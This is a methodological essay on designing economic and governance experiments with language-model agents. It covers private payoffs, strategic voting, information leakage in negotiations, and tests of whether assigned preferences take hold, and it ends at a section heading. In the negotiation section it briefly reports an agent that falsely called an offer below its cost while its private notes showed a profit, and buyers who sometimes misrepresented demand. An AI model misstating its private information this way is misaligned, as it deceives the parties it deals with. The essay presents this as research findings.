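A decision rule is more useful as a comparison. The researcher can give two groups the same payoffs and goal, but give only one of them the rule. If the group with the rule picks A, that shows its agents can read the table and fill in the ballot. If the group without the rule picks B, its ballots help to show why. Strategic voting would move only the voters who like C best. If the three voters who like A best have also moved to B, the more likely cause is a leaning toward compromise, and the payoffs don't yet dominate.

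## Keeping each agent's payoffs private

Agents that follow their payoffs may still act differently once they learn what the others stand to gain. One reason is that models such as GPT-4o tend to split money evenly, which an agent can do only if it knows how much there is to split. Suppose a seller with a cost of $30 is offered $60. If the buyer values the item at $90, the offer divides the gains equally. If the buyer values it at $62, the seller gets 94 percent of the gains. A seller that knows only its own cost can't tell these cases apart.

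The other reason is strategy, since an agent can use what it knows about the others to get more for itself.

### What a strategic voter needs to know

In the seven-voter example, the two voters who like C best can stop A from winning a plurality vote by switching to B. If they see the whole payoff table, they can work out that switching would give them a payoff of 60 each instead of nothing. B then wins, although no agent's preferences have changed.

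B beats A outright only if both C supporters switch to B. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) defines a profitable manipulation as a ballot that gets one voter a better outcome than a sincere ballot would, with everyone else's ballots held fixed. If only one C supporter switches, A and B tie three-three, so the switch is profitable by this definition only if the tie-breaking rule favors B.

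The two B supporters could likewise switch to C, since they would get 40 instead of nothing if C won. If both pairs switch at once, A wins again. The table shows that five of the seven voters prefer B to C, which is some reason for the agents to settle on B, but they all have to draw that conclusion. Disclosure therefore makes B more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Hiding the payoffs does not prevent strategic voting if the institution reveals equivalent information. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that under plurality, the current vote totals are enough for a voter to tell whether voting strategically would help. A poll or a running count would therefore show the C supporters that their policy is behind.

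A partial leak does less damage, at least with cautious voters. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) proves that in a plurality election with at least five voters, a voter who knows about at most half of them cannot manipulate the vote for gain without risking a worse outcome. With seven voters, this covers an agent that knows about three others. But an agent told to maximize its expected points may take a gamble that a cautious voter would refuse.

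A different voting rule would not remove the problem entirely. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every deterministic rule that allows at least three possible winners and has no dictator gives some voter, in some situation, a reason to misreport their preferences. Hoshino and colleagues found that their language-model agents misreported extensively under the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to applicants who ranked an option first and so penalizes those who rank a popular option first and don't get it.

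Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues wrote a program that tries every ballot a voter could submit and records which ones would help that voter. A researcher can run the same check on a payoff table before the experiment, extending it to pairs of voters where necessary. The check is also useful afterward, because an insincere ballot that could not have helped the voter points to a mistake or a default leaning.

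### How payoffs leak

The simplest way for payoffs to leak is through how the simulation is programmed. A researcher might put the whole payoff table in a prompt that every agent receives, let the agents share a memory file, or use a single call to the model to write the speeches of all seven voters. Giving each agent a separate prompt prevents this. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) built each prompt from fixed instructions and an information card with only the facts that agent was supposed to have. Their bargaining agents also saw the public conversation, but not each other's private reasoning. A researcher can check such a setup before relying on it by using code to search everything an agent received for the other agents' payoffs.

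Conversation is harder to control, because the agents may reveal their payoffs themselves. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 200 simulated negotiations, in which three to seven agents had up to ten rounds to reach an agreement, such as a power-grid contract. Each agent had private facts that affected what it could accept. In one condition, the prompt listed the facts to keep secret and the penalties for revealing them. In the other, the agent had to work out which facts were sensitive. GPT-5 then read each transcript and judged whether a reader could infer each private fact, in part or in full.

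| Model | Leaked without explicit instructions | Leaked with explicit instructions | Partial leaks, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 21.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 48.0% |

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the others from 2025, so current models may leak less. The agents also had a reason to reveal their private facts, since they could solve each task by pooling them. Agents in a committee discussion have a similar reason, because the easiest way to argue for a clinic is to explain how much one needs it. The instructions reduced leakage by only 4 to 10 percentage points, so a researcher shouldn't rely on them alone. A filter that blocks messages containing payoff numbers would probably also miss many leaks, because most of the leaks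 were partial and an agent can hint at its payoffs by writing that a policy "does nothing for me."

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied what agents reveal when nobody forbids it. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated supply contracts, which set a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product would be high or low, and its prompt described this knowledge as a private advantage. Another language model classified the buyers' messages. In an average negotiation, high-demand buyers truthfully stated or implied their level of demand in 48.2 percent of their turns, and low-demand buyers did so in 52.1 percent. They misrepresented it in only 4.0 and 1.4 percent of their turns, respectively.

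Low-demand buyers have a good reason to reveal their type, since weak demand justifies a lower payment, while high-demand buyers have a reason to hide theirs. Yet high-demand buyers stated their type outright more often, in 27.2 percent of turns compared with 21.3 percent for low-demand buyers. This looks more like a default tendency toward openness than a strategy.

A researcher can close this channel by allowing only numerical offers, but that changes the institution. When Liang and Xu did this, the agreement rate fell from 98.9 to 96.4 percent and efficiency fell from 95.4 to 92.8 percent. The division of the gains changed more for some models. For example, with GPT-5-mini on both sides, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent.

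Offers can also reveal payoffs. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, buyers who made the first offer asked for an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so a seller could usually guess from the quantity whether demand was high or low. Nobody can prevent this without ending the negotiation, and economists would not want to, because markets work partly through bids that reveal what people want.

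Conversation may also give agents false information. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 rejected an offer of 25 as below its cost, although it wrote in its private notes that the price would bring a profit of 2.6. The buyer, GPT-5.1, concluded that the cost was probably above 25. They never reached a deal, even though both would have gained from the buyer's last offer of 26.

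### What agents can guess

An agent may infer the others' payoffs even when it isn't told them. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), four agents played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. When the researchers hid the payoffs, the agents had to infer the incentives from the story, and it is easy to guess what an industrialist and an activist want from a pollution rule. Well-known games cause the same problem, since a model that recognizes the Prisoner's Dilemma can infer the other player's payoffs.

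The researcher can prevent most of this guessing with neutral role names and payoffs drawn at random for each run. In repeated play, the payoffs may also need to change between rounds. Smith did something similar in his markets with rising demand, where he dealt the buyers' new cards at random. A buyer who had bid high in one period could have a low value in the next, so past bids revealed little about any one buyer's current value.

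Even when payoffs are random, agents that run on the same model can predict each other's behavior by considering what they would do in the other's place. Suppose the seven voters know each other's rankings but cannot talk. Two human C supporters might each doubt that the other will switch to B, whereas two copies of one model may reason identically and either both switch or both hold out. Neither result would show how well plurality works for voters who think differently.

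Shared habits can affect a result even if the agents do not try to predict each other. In Liang and Xu's experiment, Gemini-3-Pro got 53.9 percent of the gains as a buyer negotiating with a copy of itself, and 66.7 percent as a buyer facing the leading OpenAI and Alibaba models. Gemini opened with aggressive offers, which Liang and Xu suggest cancelled out when both sides made them. Separate prompts cannot remove such effects. The researcher can measure them by repeating the comparison with a mixture of models, although models from different developers probably learned from much of the same text.

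### Ten models under three levels of disclosure

Erdogan and colleagues varied privacy on purpose. They had ten models trade, bargain and bid against copies of themselves, with instructions to maximize their own gains. Between conditions, they changed only the information card:

| | Least | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in several resources | Own values | Also the other agent's ranking of the resources | Also the other agent's exact values |
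| Bargaining over one item | Own value or cost | Also that a profitable price exists | Both the value and the cost |
| Double auction | Own value or cost | Also the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs | Everyone's exact values and costs |

They scored every outcome with the true values they had assigned.

The auctions had three buyers and three sellers, who each submitted one sealed price. Code matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next pair, as long as the bid was at least as high as the ask. Moving from coarse to full disclosure reduced the realized gains from 94.6 to 64.1 percent of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5, from 97.4 to 62.1 percent for Grok 4.7, and from 97 to 78 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The drop was smaller for GPT-5.1, from 98.9 to 91.0 percent. Nine of the ten models did worse with full disclosure, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did better.

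The right buyers and sellers still ended up paired, and the pairs could have produced more than 99 percent of the possible gains. But sellers asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers running on every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. Suppose a buyer with a value of 90 faces a seller with a cost of 30. With private payoffs, the buyer might bid 70 and the seller might ask 50, and they would trade at 60. If each knows the other's value or cost, the buyer may bid 40 and the seller may ask 80. They then fail to trade and lose a combined gain of 60, because each tried to take most of it.

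This could reflect either a concern about fairness or a better-informed attempt to profit. Showing the exact values to only one side helps separate the two explanations. In all four models that Erdogan and colleagues tested this way, sellers got a smaller share of the gains when only the buyers saw the values, and a larger share when only the sellers saw them. That is more consistent with agents using the information for their own benefit than with agents trying to even out the gains.

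Smith's human traders had also done well without complete information, but they could revise their offers over several periods. A seller in the sealed auction could not lower an ask that was too high. The losses under full disclosure might therefore be smaller in an auction like Smith's.

In trade, the effect of full disclosure depended on the model. Two agents traded two resources using up to eight messages. Full disclosure lowered realized gains from 97.7 to 90.8 percent for GPT-6 Sol and from 97.2 to 88.4 percent for GPT-5.1. It raised them from 72.1 to 85.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 68.9 to 79.0 percent for GPT-6 Luna. The models that improved had been missing good trades, and the exact values helped them find some. GPT-6 Sol already found nearly all of them with rankings alone. In markets where the second agent had more opportunity to take gains from the first, full disclosure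 raised the second agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the first agent's by 22.5.

Full disclosure helped almost every model when the trades were harder to find. With ten resources instead of two, nine models realized more gains under full disclosure than under coarse disclosure, and GPT-6 Sol stayed about the same. GPT-5.1, which had lost gains with two resources, rose from 63.8 to 80.4 percent.

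For bargaining over a single item, Erdogan and colleagues used a score that also measures balance. If the buyer's value is $v$, the seller's cost is $c$ and the price is $p$, the score is

$$W(p) = \frac{4(v-p)(p-c)}{(v-c)^2}$$

An equal split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36, and no deal scores 0. With six messages, full disclosure raised the score for seven models, including GPT-6 Sol, from 0.71 to 0.83. Grok 4.7's score fell from 0.71 to 0.17, even though its agreement rate rose from 80 to 100 percent. Every Grok pair made a profitable deal, so the result was perfectly efficient, but sellers got 98.7 percent of the gains when they made the first offer and 17.4 percent when they did not. A researcher's verdict on disclosure can therefore depend on whether the governance outcome being measured is the total payoff or how it is divided.

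Some of these results also changed when different models were paired. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained from full disclosure in auctions against copies of itself, but all six pairings of four models, including the three with Gemini, did worse under full disclosure, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. The error bars reflect variation between markets but not between repeated runs of the same market, so small changes, such as Claude Sonnet 5's fall from 93.6 to 92.0 percent in the auctions, may be due to chance.

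### When everyone's interests are public

One objection is that private payoffs make the experiment less like real governance. Members of a town council usually know who wants a road and who wants a clinic, and much of politics consists of acting on that knowledge. An experiment that always hides these preferences may favor rules that would work differently in an actual council.

The researcher can answer this by varying disclosure deliberately and running every institution at each level. For the seven voters, the predicted efficiencies are:

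| | Payoffs private | Payoffs public |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 57% | 100% |
| Pairwise majority | 100% | 100% |

The private column assumes sincere voting, which is reasonable when an agent has no reason to think its favorite policy is behind. The public column assumes that the two C supporters coordinate on B under plurality. Under pairwise majority, one of them could rank A above B, and A would then beat B four to three. B would still beat C and C would still beat A, so no policy would beat both of the others. If the winner were then drawn at random, the C supporters would average 53 points, less than the 60 they get from B, so they have no reason to try this. They would have a reason if the rules chose C in such cases.

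A researcher who ran only one column would reach the wrong conclusion about councils in the other. If agents could see the table under plurality but not under pairwise majority, the researcher would find no difference between the rules, because the disclosure would hide it.

Members of real councils often know each other's positions better than how strongly they hold them. A simulation can represent this with coarse disclosure, such as revealing each agent's ranking of the options but not its exact payoffs. The C supporters would need only the rankings for the plurality vote, but exact payoffs matter more if members can bargain over amendments. The researcher could also let agents decide what to reveal, but should treat that as a separate condition because their claims may be incomplete or false.

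The institution, instead of its members, could be given the payoff information. On 30 of the trading markets, Erdogan and colleagues had a third copy of the model propose an exchange that would maximize total gains, which both traders had to accept. This mediator did best with exact values and came close to the maximum, while traders who negotiated directly did better with rankings alone. The mediator also had a different goal and procedure, so the two setups differed in more than who had the information. For the seven voters, a clerk could similarly see every payoff and draft a budget, which the members would then accept or reject knowing only their own payoffs.

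## Testing whether the preferences took hold

Researchers can't tell from the votes in a governance task whether the agents acted on their payoffs. When a voter who likes policy C best votes for B under plurality rule, it may be voting strategically or following a tendency to compromise. Researchers therefore have to test the preferences beforehand, in situations that don't involve other voters.

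The simplest way to test whether a preference took hold is to tell the agent that the group will adopt whatever it picks. An agent that likes C best then has no strategic reason to pick anything else. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) describes the same problem of inferring preferences from choices in games of cooperation. A player that contributes little to a common fund may care little about its partner, but it may also fail to plan ahead or give little weight to future benefits.

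The tests should use the same model, settings, persona and background story as the governance task. Each question should go to a fresh copy of the agent, because an answer such as "I prefer A" would otherwise stay in the context and could influence the agent's later vote.

### Five tests, from recall to swapped payoffs

One of the three voters who like A best has the payoff formula $15r + 5h - 50$, where $r$ and $h$ are millions of dollars for roads and clinics. This gives it 100 points for A, 70 for B and 0 for C. The tests for this voter could look like this:

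| Test | Example | Answer that follows the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How many points do you lose if the group picks B instead of A? | 30 |
| Obvious choice | You alone decide. Budget 1 has $6 million for roads and $6 million for clinics. Budget 2 has $4 million and $5 million. | Budget 1 |
| Conflict | You alone decide between A and B. Many people see B as a fair compromise. | A |
| Weight recovery | You alone decide. Budget 1 has $7 million for roads and $2 million for clinics. Budget 2 has $5 million and $7 million. | Budget 1, by 5 points |
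| Swap | The same questions, after the agent receives the payoffs of a voter who likes C best | The answers for the new payoffs |

The recall test comes first because an agent that can't state its payoffs will probably fail the other tests too. Wang and colleagues include comprehension questions among the standard practices of human experiments, and experimenters with many participants can exclude those who fail. In the example, the agent has to calculate a difference, so it can't answer by copying a number from its prompt.

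But an agent can know its payoffs without acting on them. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, told models that a simulated user had a certain trait, such as liking risk, and had no preference on an unrelated matter, such as color. The models then chose for the user, for example between an orange phone case and a gray one. The user's attitude to risk should not affect that choice. In 515 of 800 combinations of model and question, the model correctly reported the lack of preference at least 90 percent of the time, yet its choices shifted by more than 15 percentage points when the researchers reversed the other trait.

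In an obvious choice, one option is better in every respect that affects the payoff. An agent that picks the worse option has probably misread the question or isn't trying to earn points. Most models will choose correctly, so passing is weak evidence that the preferences took hold. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios without reasoning first. When one portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk, every model favored it in every pair. But when the two options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve almost always picked the same label.

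A habit like this can distort any choice between options of similar value. Suppose an agent slightly prefers Y to X but also favors whichever option comes first. It might pick X 73 percent of the time when X comes first and 5 percent when X comes second. A researcher who always listed X first would conclude that the agent prefers X. Buchanan and Foster avoided this error by presenting each pair in both orders and combining the results. In this example, the average for X is 39 percent, which correctly puts Y ahead.

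In conflict questions, the payoffs favor a different choice from the agent's default leaning. These questions matter most because in the others the payoffs and the leaning may agree. To measure how strong the leaning is, the researcher can raise the stakes until the agent switches. Conflict questions can only detect leanings the researcher has thought of, and their wording may hide even those. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, asked models to divide money between themselves and someone else. Most models split it about evenly, but kept more when the researchers presented the same decision as a currency exchange. An agent could therefore follow its payoffs in a conflict question about abstract points but revert to its default leaning when the governance prompt mentions neighbors.

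Cook and colleagues also found that models sometimes recognized textbook games and referred to the economics literature in their reasoning. A model that keeps all the money in such a game may only be repeating the textbook answer. Conflict questions are therefore safer when they use the governance task's scenario and new numbers.

Weight recovery checks whether the agent trades roads against clinics at the assigned rate. The researcher has it choose between many new pairs of budgets and fits the curve

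$$P(\text{Budget 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_r \Delta r + b_h \Delta h)}}$$

where $\Delta r$ and $\Delta h$ are the extra millions that Budget 1 has for roads and clinics. The ratio $b_r / b_h$ should be 3, because the formula pays 15 points for roads and 5 for clinics. The size of the two coefficients shows how reliably the agent picks the better budget, so a noisy agent can still have the right ratio. In the table's example, Budget 1 has $2 million more for roads and $5 million less for clinics. An agent with a ratio of 3 prefers Budget 1, because the roads are worth as much to it as $6 million for clinics. An agent with a ratio of 2 prefers Budget 2. Close calls like this one are the most informative, since agents with quite different weights would agree on the easy pairs.

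Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have a risk aversion of 0.0001 and 0.0045 on their scale, then estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456 from new choices. Their standard errors, 0.000003 and 0.000017, put both targets outside the 95 percent confidence intervals, although they write that both lie within them. The estimates are still only 13 percent and 1 percent off. With enough data, even a harmless error becomes statistically significant, so a researcher should decide in advance how large an error is acceptable.

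Preferences stated in words are harder to recover. Abels and colleagues gave three open models descriptions of 24 combinations of priorities, such as caring only about one's own money or equally about money and the environment. The weights they inferred from play broadly matched the instructions, but the discrepancies varied with the priority, the model and the game.

Weights recovered from choices between pairs may also not hold when a third option is present. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which should leave the odds between those two unchanged. They scored how well the odds held from 0 to 1, with higher scores for smaller changes. The twelve models' averages ranged from 0.12, which corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, to 0.92, which corresponds to a change of about 17 percent. Such changes rarely reverse a strong preference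 but can easily reverse a weak one. A plurality ballot lists three policies and a pairwise vote lists two, so the researcher should test both kinds of question.

The swap test gives an agent another voter's payoffs without changing its name, persona or speaking order. If the payoffs control the agent, its choices should change to match the other voter's. If its choices stay the same, they probably came from something else in the prompt or from the model.

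However, choices can move in the right direction by the wrong amount. Ren and colleagues had models choose between a volatile fund and a stable one for users who liked or disliked risk and had no preference about color. Changing the user's attitude to risk shifted the choices by 95 percentage points when the volatile fund's brochure had a vivid color, but by only 69.5 points when the stable fund's did, although the prompt said the colors were random. The models would have passed a simple swap test in both cases.

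Their results give another reason to break ties in an agent's payoffs, since the models handled indifference badly. When the prompt gave the user a color preference, the user's other trait affected unrelated choices in at most 3.6 percent of the test scenarios for any model. When the prompt stated that the user had no color preference, the other trait affected unrelated choices in 38 to 76 percent of scenarios, depending on the model.

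### A consistency index and what it leaves out

Economists often check whether a person's choices could come from maximizing anything at all. Suppose an agent has $20 million to spend on road and clinic projects. Under the first budget, a road project costs $2 million and a clinic project $1 million, and the agent buys 9 road projects and 2 clinic projects. Under the second budget, the prices are reversed, and it buys 4 road projects and 8 clinic projects.

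Under the first budget, the agent chose 9 and 2 when it could have bought 4 and 8 for $16 million, so it seems to prefer 9 and 2. Under the second, it chose 4 and 8 when it could have bought 9 and 2 for $13 million, so it seems to prefer 4 and 8. No goal for which more projects are better can explain both choices.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those that appear only through a chain of choices. As Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP if and only if they maximize some well-behaved utility function.

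Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, measures how serious a violation is. It asks how much one would have to shrink the budgets to make the contradiction disappear. If the agent chose bundle $x_t$ at prices $p_t$, another bundle $x_s$ counts as affordable only when

$$p_t \cdot x_s \le e \,(p_t \cdot x_t)$$

The index is the largest $e$ between 0 and 1 at which no contradiction remains. In the example, the 4 and 8 would have cost 80 percent of the first budget, and the 9 and 2 would have cost 65 percent of the second. The contradiction depends on both comparisons, so it disappears once $e$ falls below 0.80, and the index is 0.80.

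A perfect score doesn't mean that the agent maximized the function it was supposed to. Suppose the assigned payoffs are 3 points for each road project and 1 for each clinic project:

| Agent | First budget (roads, clinics) | Second budget (roads, clinics) | CCEI | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the payoffs | 10, 0 | 20, 0 | 1 | 90 |
| Splits the money evenly | 5, 10 | 10, 5 | 1 | 60 |
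| Buys only clinics | 0, 20 | 0, 10 | 1 | 30 |
| Agent from the example | 9, 2 | 4, 8 | 0.80 | 49 |

The agent that buys only clinics is perfectly consistent but earns a third of the available points, fewer than the inconsistent agent. Economists use the index because they usually don't know what a person wants. A researcher who wrote the payoffs can score the choices by points, then use the index to help explain a low score. If the index is high, the agent is probably pursuing some other goal, and if it is low, the agent is more likely to be confused or erratic.

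Andrews also notes that the index can equal 1 even though GARP fails, if a bundle costs exactly as much as the budget. Drawing the prices at random avoids this technical flaw.

### Wang and colleagues' tests and tactics

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models early on, giving GPT-3.5 budget tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. According to Andrews, the model's average index exceeded 0.997 in all four areas.

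Wang and colleagues repeated the risk and sharing tasks in 2025 to see which features of an experiment affect the score. In each of 25 rounds, a model divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates. In the risk tasks, only one account, picked at random, paid out. In the sharing tasks, one account belonged to another agent. Each model completed the 25 rounds 100 times.

| Model | Risk: one question at a time | Risk: all 25 at once | Risk: multiple choice | Sharing: one question at a time | Sharing: all 25 at once | Sharing: multiple choice |
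|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

In comparable experiments, people average between 0.86 and 0.98. The two larger models were almost perfectly consistent in every format, while the two small ones were less consistent when they had to answer all 25 questions at once or choose from a list of 21 allocations.

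Personas, such as an occupation or an age, had no significant effect on any model's consistency. But they significantly changed 36 percent of the results in a separate set of games, including the dictator and ultimatum games. A persona can therefore change an agent's preferences without making it less consistent. The consistency finding may not generalize, since Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

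Newer models have replaced all four, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. Models have also been highly consistent in later tests, at least in simple choices. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, when a model ranked X above Y and Y above Z, it also ranked X above Z in 86 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model.

Wang and colleagues' practical advice has aged better than their scores. They recommend seven tactics:

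- Keep the model's default temperature, which controls how random its wording is, and fix the random seed.
- Avoid personas unless the research question requires them.
- State the same payment rule that human subjects would receive.
- Include examples and comprehension questions, especially for complex tasks.
- Ask multiple questions one at a time, in a continuing dialogue.
- Let the model answer freely instead of choosing from a list, where possible.
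- Report the share of invalid answers.

Separate conversations give better evidence of an assigned preference than a continuing dialogue, where earlier answers stay in the context and the agent may simply repeat them. The answer format should also match the ballot or bid that the institution will use, even if free-form answers would look more consistent.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

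An agent can also appear to have different preferences depending on what kind of answer it gives. An 80 percent chance of $10 and a 20 percent chance of $40 are both worth $8 on average. In experiments since the 1970s, many people offered such a pair have chosen the safer gamble but named a higher selling price for the riskier one.

A preregistered experiment in 2026 found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of this kind and 8 pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. In separate calls, each model had to choose between the two gambles, price the safer one and price the riskier one. With three wordings, two reasoning settings and ten repetitions, the experiment made 25,920 calls.

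Let $p$ be the share of choices that favor the safer gamble, and $q$ the share of price comparisons that do. If one draws a choice and a price comparison at random, they disagree with probability

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 80 percent of the time but prices it higher only 35 percent of the time. If its choices and prices are paired at random, they conflict in 59 percent of pairs. Some of that could be noise, since a model that favored the safer gamble 80 percent of the time in both formats would still give conflicting answers in 32 percent of pairs. But however the answers are paired, the share that conflict must be at least the difference between the two rates, $|p - q|$, which is 45 percent here.

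With the main wording, the models' choices and prices disagreed 48.4 percent of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 percent at the highest. Noise can't explain most of this, because however the answers were paired, at least 34.2 percent had to disagree at the lowest settings and 27.1 percent at the highest. Usually the model had chosen the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher. Disagreement was rare when one gamble was plainly better, so the models could evaluate gambles when probability and prize favored the same one.

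The models had no assigned payoffs. Clear ones might reduce the problem, since an agent told to maximize expected points can calculate that both gambles are worth the same. But a researcher who has tested only choices doesn't know how an agent will act when it has to name a number. Agents make a choice under plurality rule, but they name a price in an auction and give scores under some voting rules. If they follow their payoffs in one format but not another, one institution will look worse than it is. The voter who likes A best should therefore also answer questions such as "What is the smallest number of points you would accept in place of policy B?", for which the correct answer is 70.

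### Tests that resemble the task

An agent that passes in both formats may still act differently in the governance task. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) measured 54 models' default attitudes to risk using survey questions, choices between lotteries, and advice on real people's dilemmas, such as whether to change careers. The survey answers predicted how risky a model's advice would be, but the lottery choices did not. People showed a similar pattern. A choice with exact numbers is therefore not always the more informative test, although it is still the most direct way to check a payoff schedule.

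Abels and colleagues found a similar gap in strategic settings. They gave their models 15 standard choice tasks about money, fairness and the environment. Preferences estimated from these tasks did not consistently predict how the same models played three cooperation games, but estimates from one game did help predict play in the others.

The non-strategic tests are still needed, because a strange vote would be impossible to interpret without them. But the researcher also has reason to add a test that is closer to the task and still has a clear answer. Abels and colleagues told each model exactly what rule its partner would follow, so it had little need to guess. The researcher can do the same by telling a voter who likes C best that the other six ballots are three for A and three for B, with a coin toss to break ties. Voting for C leaves A and B tied, which is worth 30 points to the voter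 on average, while voting for B brings 60. An agent that correctly chose C when it alone decided, but also votes for C here, has probably taken on its payoffs without understanding the voting rule.

### How many choices are enough

If an agent's true error rate is $p$ and its choices are independent, it makes no errors in $n$ choices with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5 percent:

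$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is close to $3/n$. An error or two raises the bound:

| Choices | Errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 150 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 150 | 1 | 3.1% |

Thirty correct answers are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 percent. If each of seven voters has a 10 percent chance of voting against its payoffs, there is a 52 percent chance that at least one does. With a 2 percent error rate, that chance falls to 13 percent.

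The formula assumes that the choices are independent, and repeated calls with one prompt usually aren't independent evidence about other prompts. GPT-4o gave 100 identical answers as responder in the ultimatum game, which is strong evidence about that prompt but little evidence about any other. Suppose a model always gets 10 percent of possible questions wrong and the rest right. If the researcher picks one question at random and asks it 30 times, the chance of seeing no errors is 90 percent. With 30 different questions picked at random, the chance is 4 percent.

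Survey researchers handle this with an effective sample size. If the researcher asks each question $m$ times, for $N$ answers in total, and answers to the same question have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Asking fifteen questions ten times each gives 150 answers, but if answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, they carry only as much information as about 27 independent answers. Answers to different questions are also less independent than they look if the questions share a template that the model misreads. The researcher should vary the numbers, the order of the options and the wording, and repeat questions only to measure how noisy the answers are. Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios for each game and repeated only 100 of them.

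### Setting the pass mark in advance

A researcher who has already seen the governance results can almost always find a reason to exclude inconvenient agents. Researchers should therefore set the pass mark before seeing those results, based on how much error the comparison can tolerate. For the seven voters, the gap between sincere plurality voting and pairwise majority is 43 points of efficiency. Errors could raise plurality's efficiency by letting B win. If each voter errs 2 percent of the time, at least one error occurs in 13 percent of elections, so plurality's average efficiency can rise by at most about 6 points. At a 10 percent error rate, it could rise by up to 23 points, more than half the gap.

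Published studies have set different thresholds for such tests. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* required its estimated preferences to predict at least 85 percent of new choices, and the worst result was 89 percent. Ren and colleagues required that at most 5 percent of scenarios show a shift of more than 15 percentage points in an unrelated choice, and that the intended effect keep at least 90 percent of its original strength. The second condition is important because an agent that ignored its instructions altogether would pass the first. Fish and colleagues screened models for competence and reliability before interpreting their risk preferences, but they deliberately chose lenient cutoffs and note that no standard one exists.

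A strict rule can also reject good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 1 percent has a 78 percent chance of making at least one error in 150 choices, so it would usually fail a rule that allows no errors. Allowing one error while keeping the upper bound on the error rate at 2 percent takes 236 choices. The rule should also apply to each kind of question separately, because an agent that passes 140 easy questions and fails all 10 conflict questions would still score 93 percent overall.

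If the agents fail, the researcher can revise the prompt and test them again, but passing the same questions after repeated revisions would only show that the prompt fits those questions. Ren and colleagues chose each model's prompt format with 162 scenarios and then tested it on 477 others. For the seven voters, the researcher could use one set of budgets to improve the prompt and another for a single final test. A model that fails the final test under one voting rule should be left out under all of them, so that the groups being compared have the same voters.

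## Detecting and limiting drift over long runs

An agent that passes every test before a run can still stop acting on its payoffs during it. By round 50, its context may hold hundreds of speeches, votes and summaries that the tests did not include. An agent has drifted if the preference it acts on has changed in a way the researcher did not intend. But a changed vote can have other causes, and each needs a different response.

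### Four explanations for a changed vote

Suppose the seven voters use plurality rule to choose among A, B and C in each of 12 rounds. One of the two agents who like C best votes for C in round 1 and for B in round 12. The agent may never have adopted its payoffs, and voted for C only because the model leans toward health care. It may have adopted them and then lost them, which is drift. It may still prefer C, but have settled for the 60 points it gets from B after seeing A win eleven times. Or the researcher may have intended the change, for example by assigning new payoffs in round 6, as Smith did with his buyers' cards.

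The votes are identical in all four cases. To tell them apart, the researcher can ask what the agent would choose if it alone decided:

| Explanation | Private choices before round 1 | Private choices in round 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopted | Don't follow the payoffs | Don't follow the payoffs |
| Adopted and lost | Follow the payoffs | Don't follow the payoffs |
| New strategy, same preference | Follow the payoffs | Follow the payoffs |
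| Intended change | Follow the old payoffs | Follow the new payoffs |

Intended change is harder to recognize in a study of deliberation, where the researcher may want arguments to change what agents value. The researcher then has no new schedule to compare the agents' choices with, and the same change of mind could count as drift in one experiment and as a finding in another. The researcher therefore has to write down beforehand which influences are allowed to change a preference.

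### A simulation of 1,200 survey respondents

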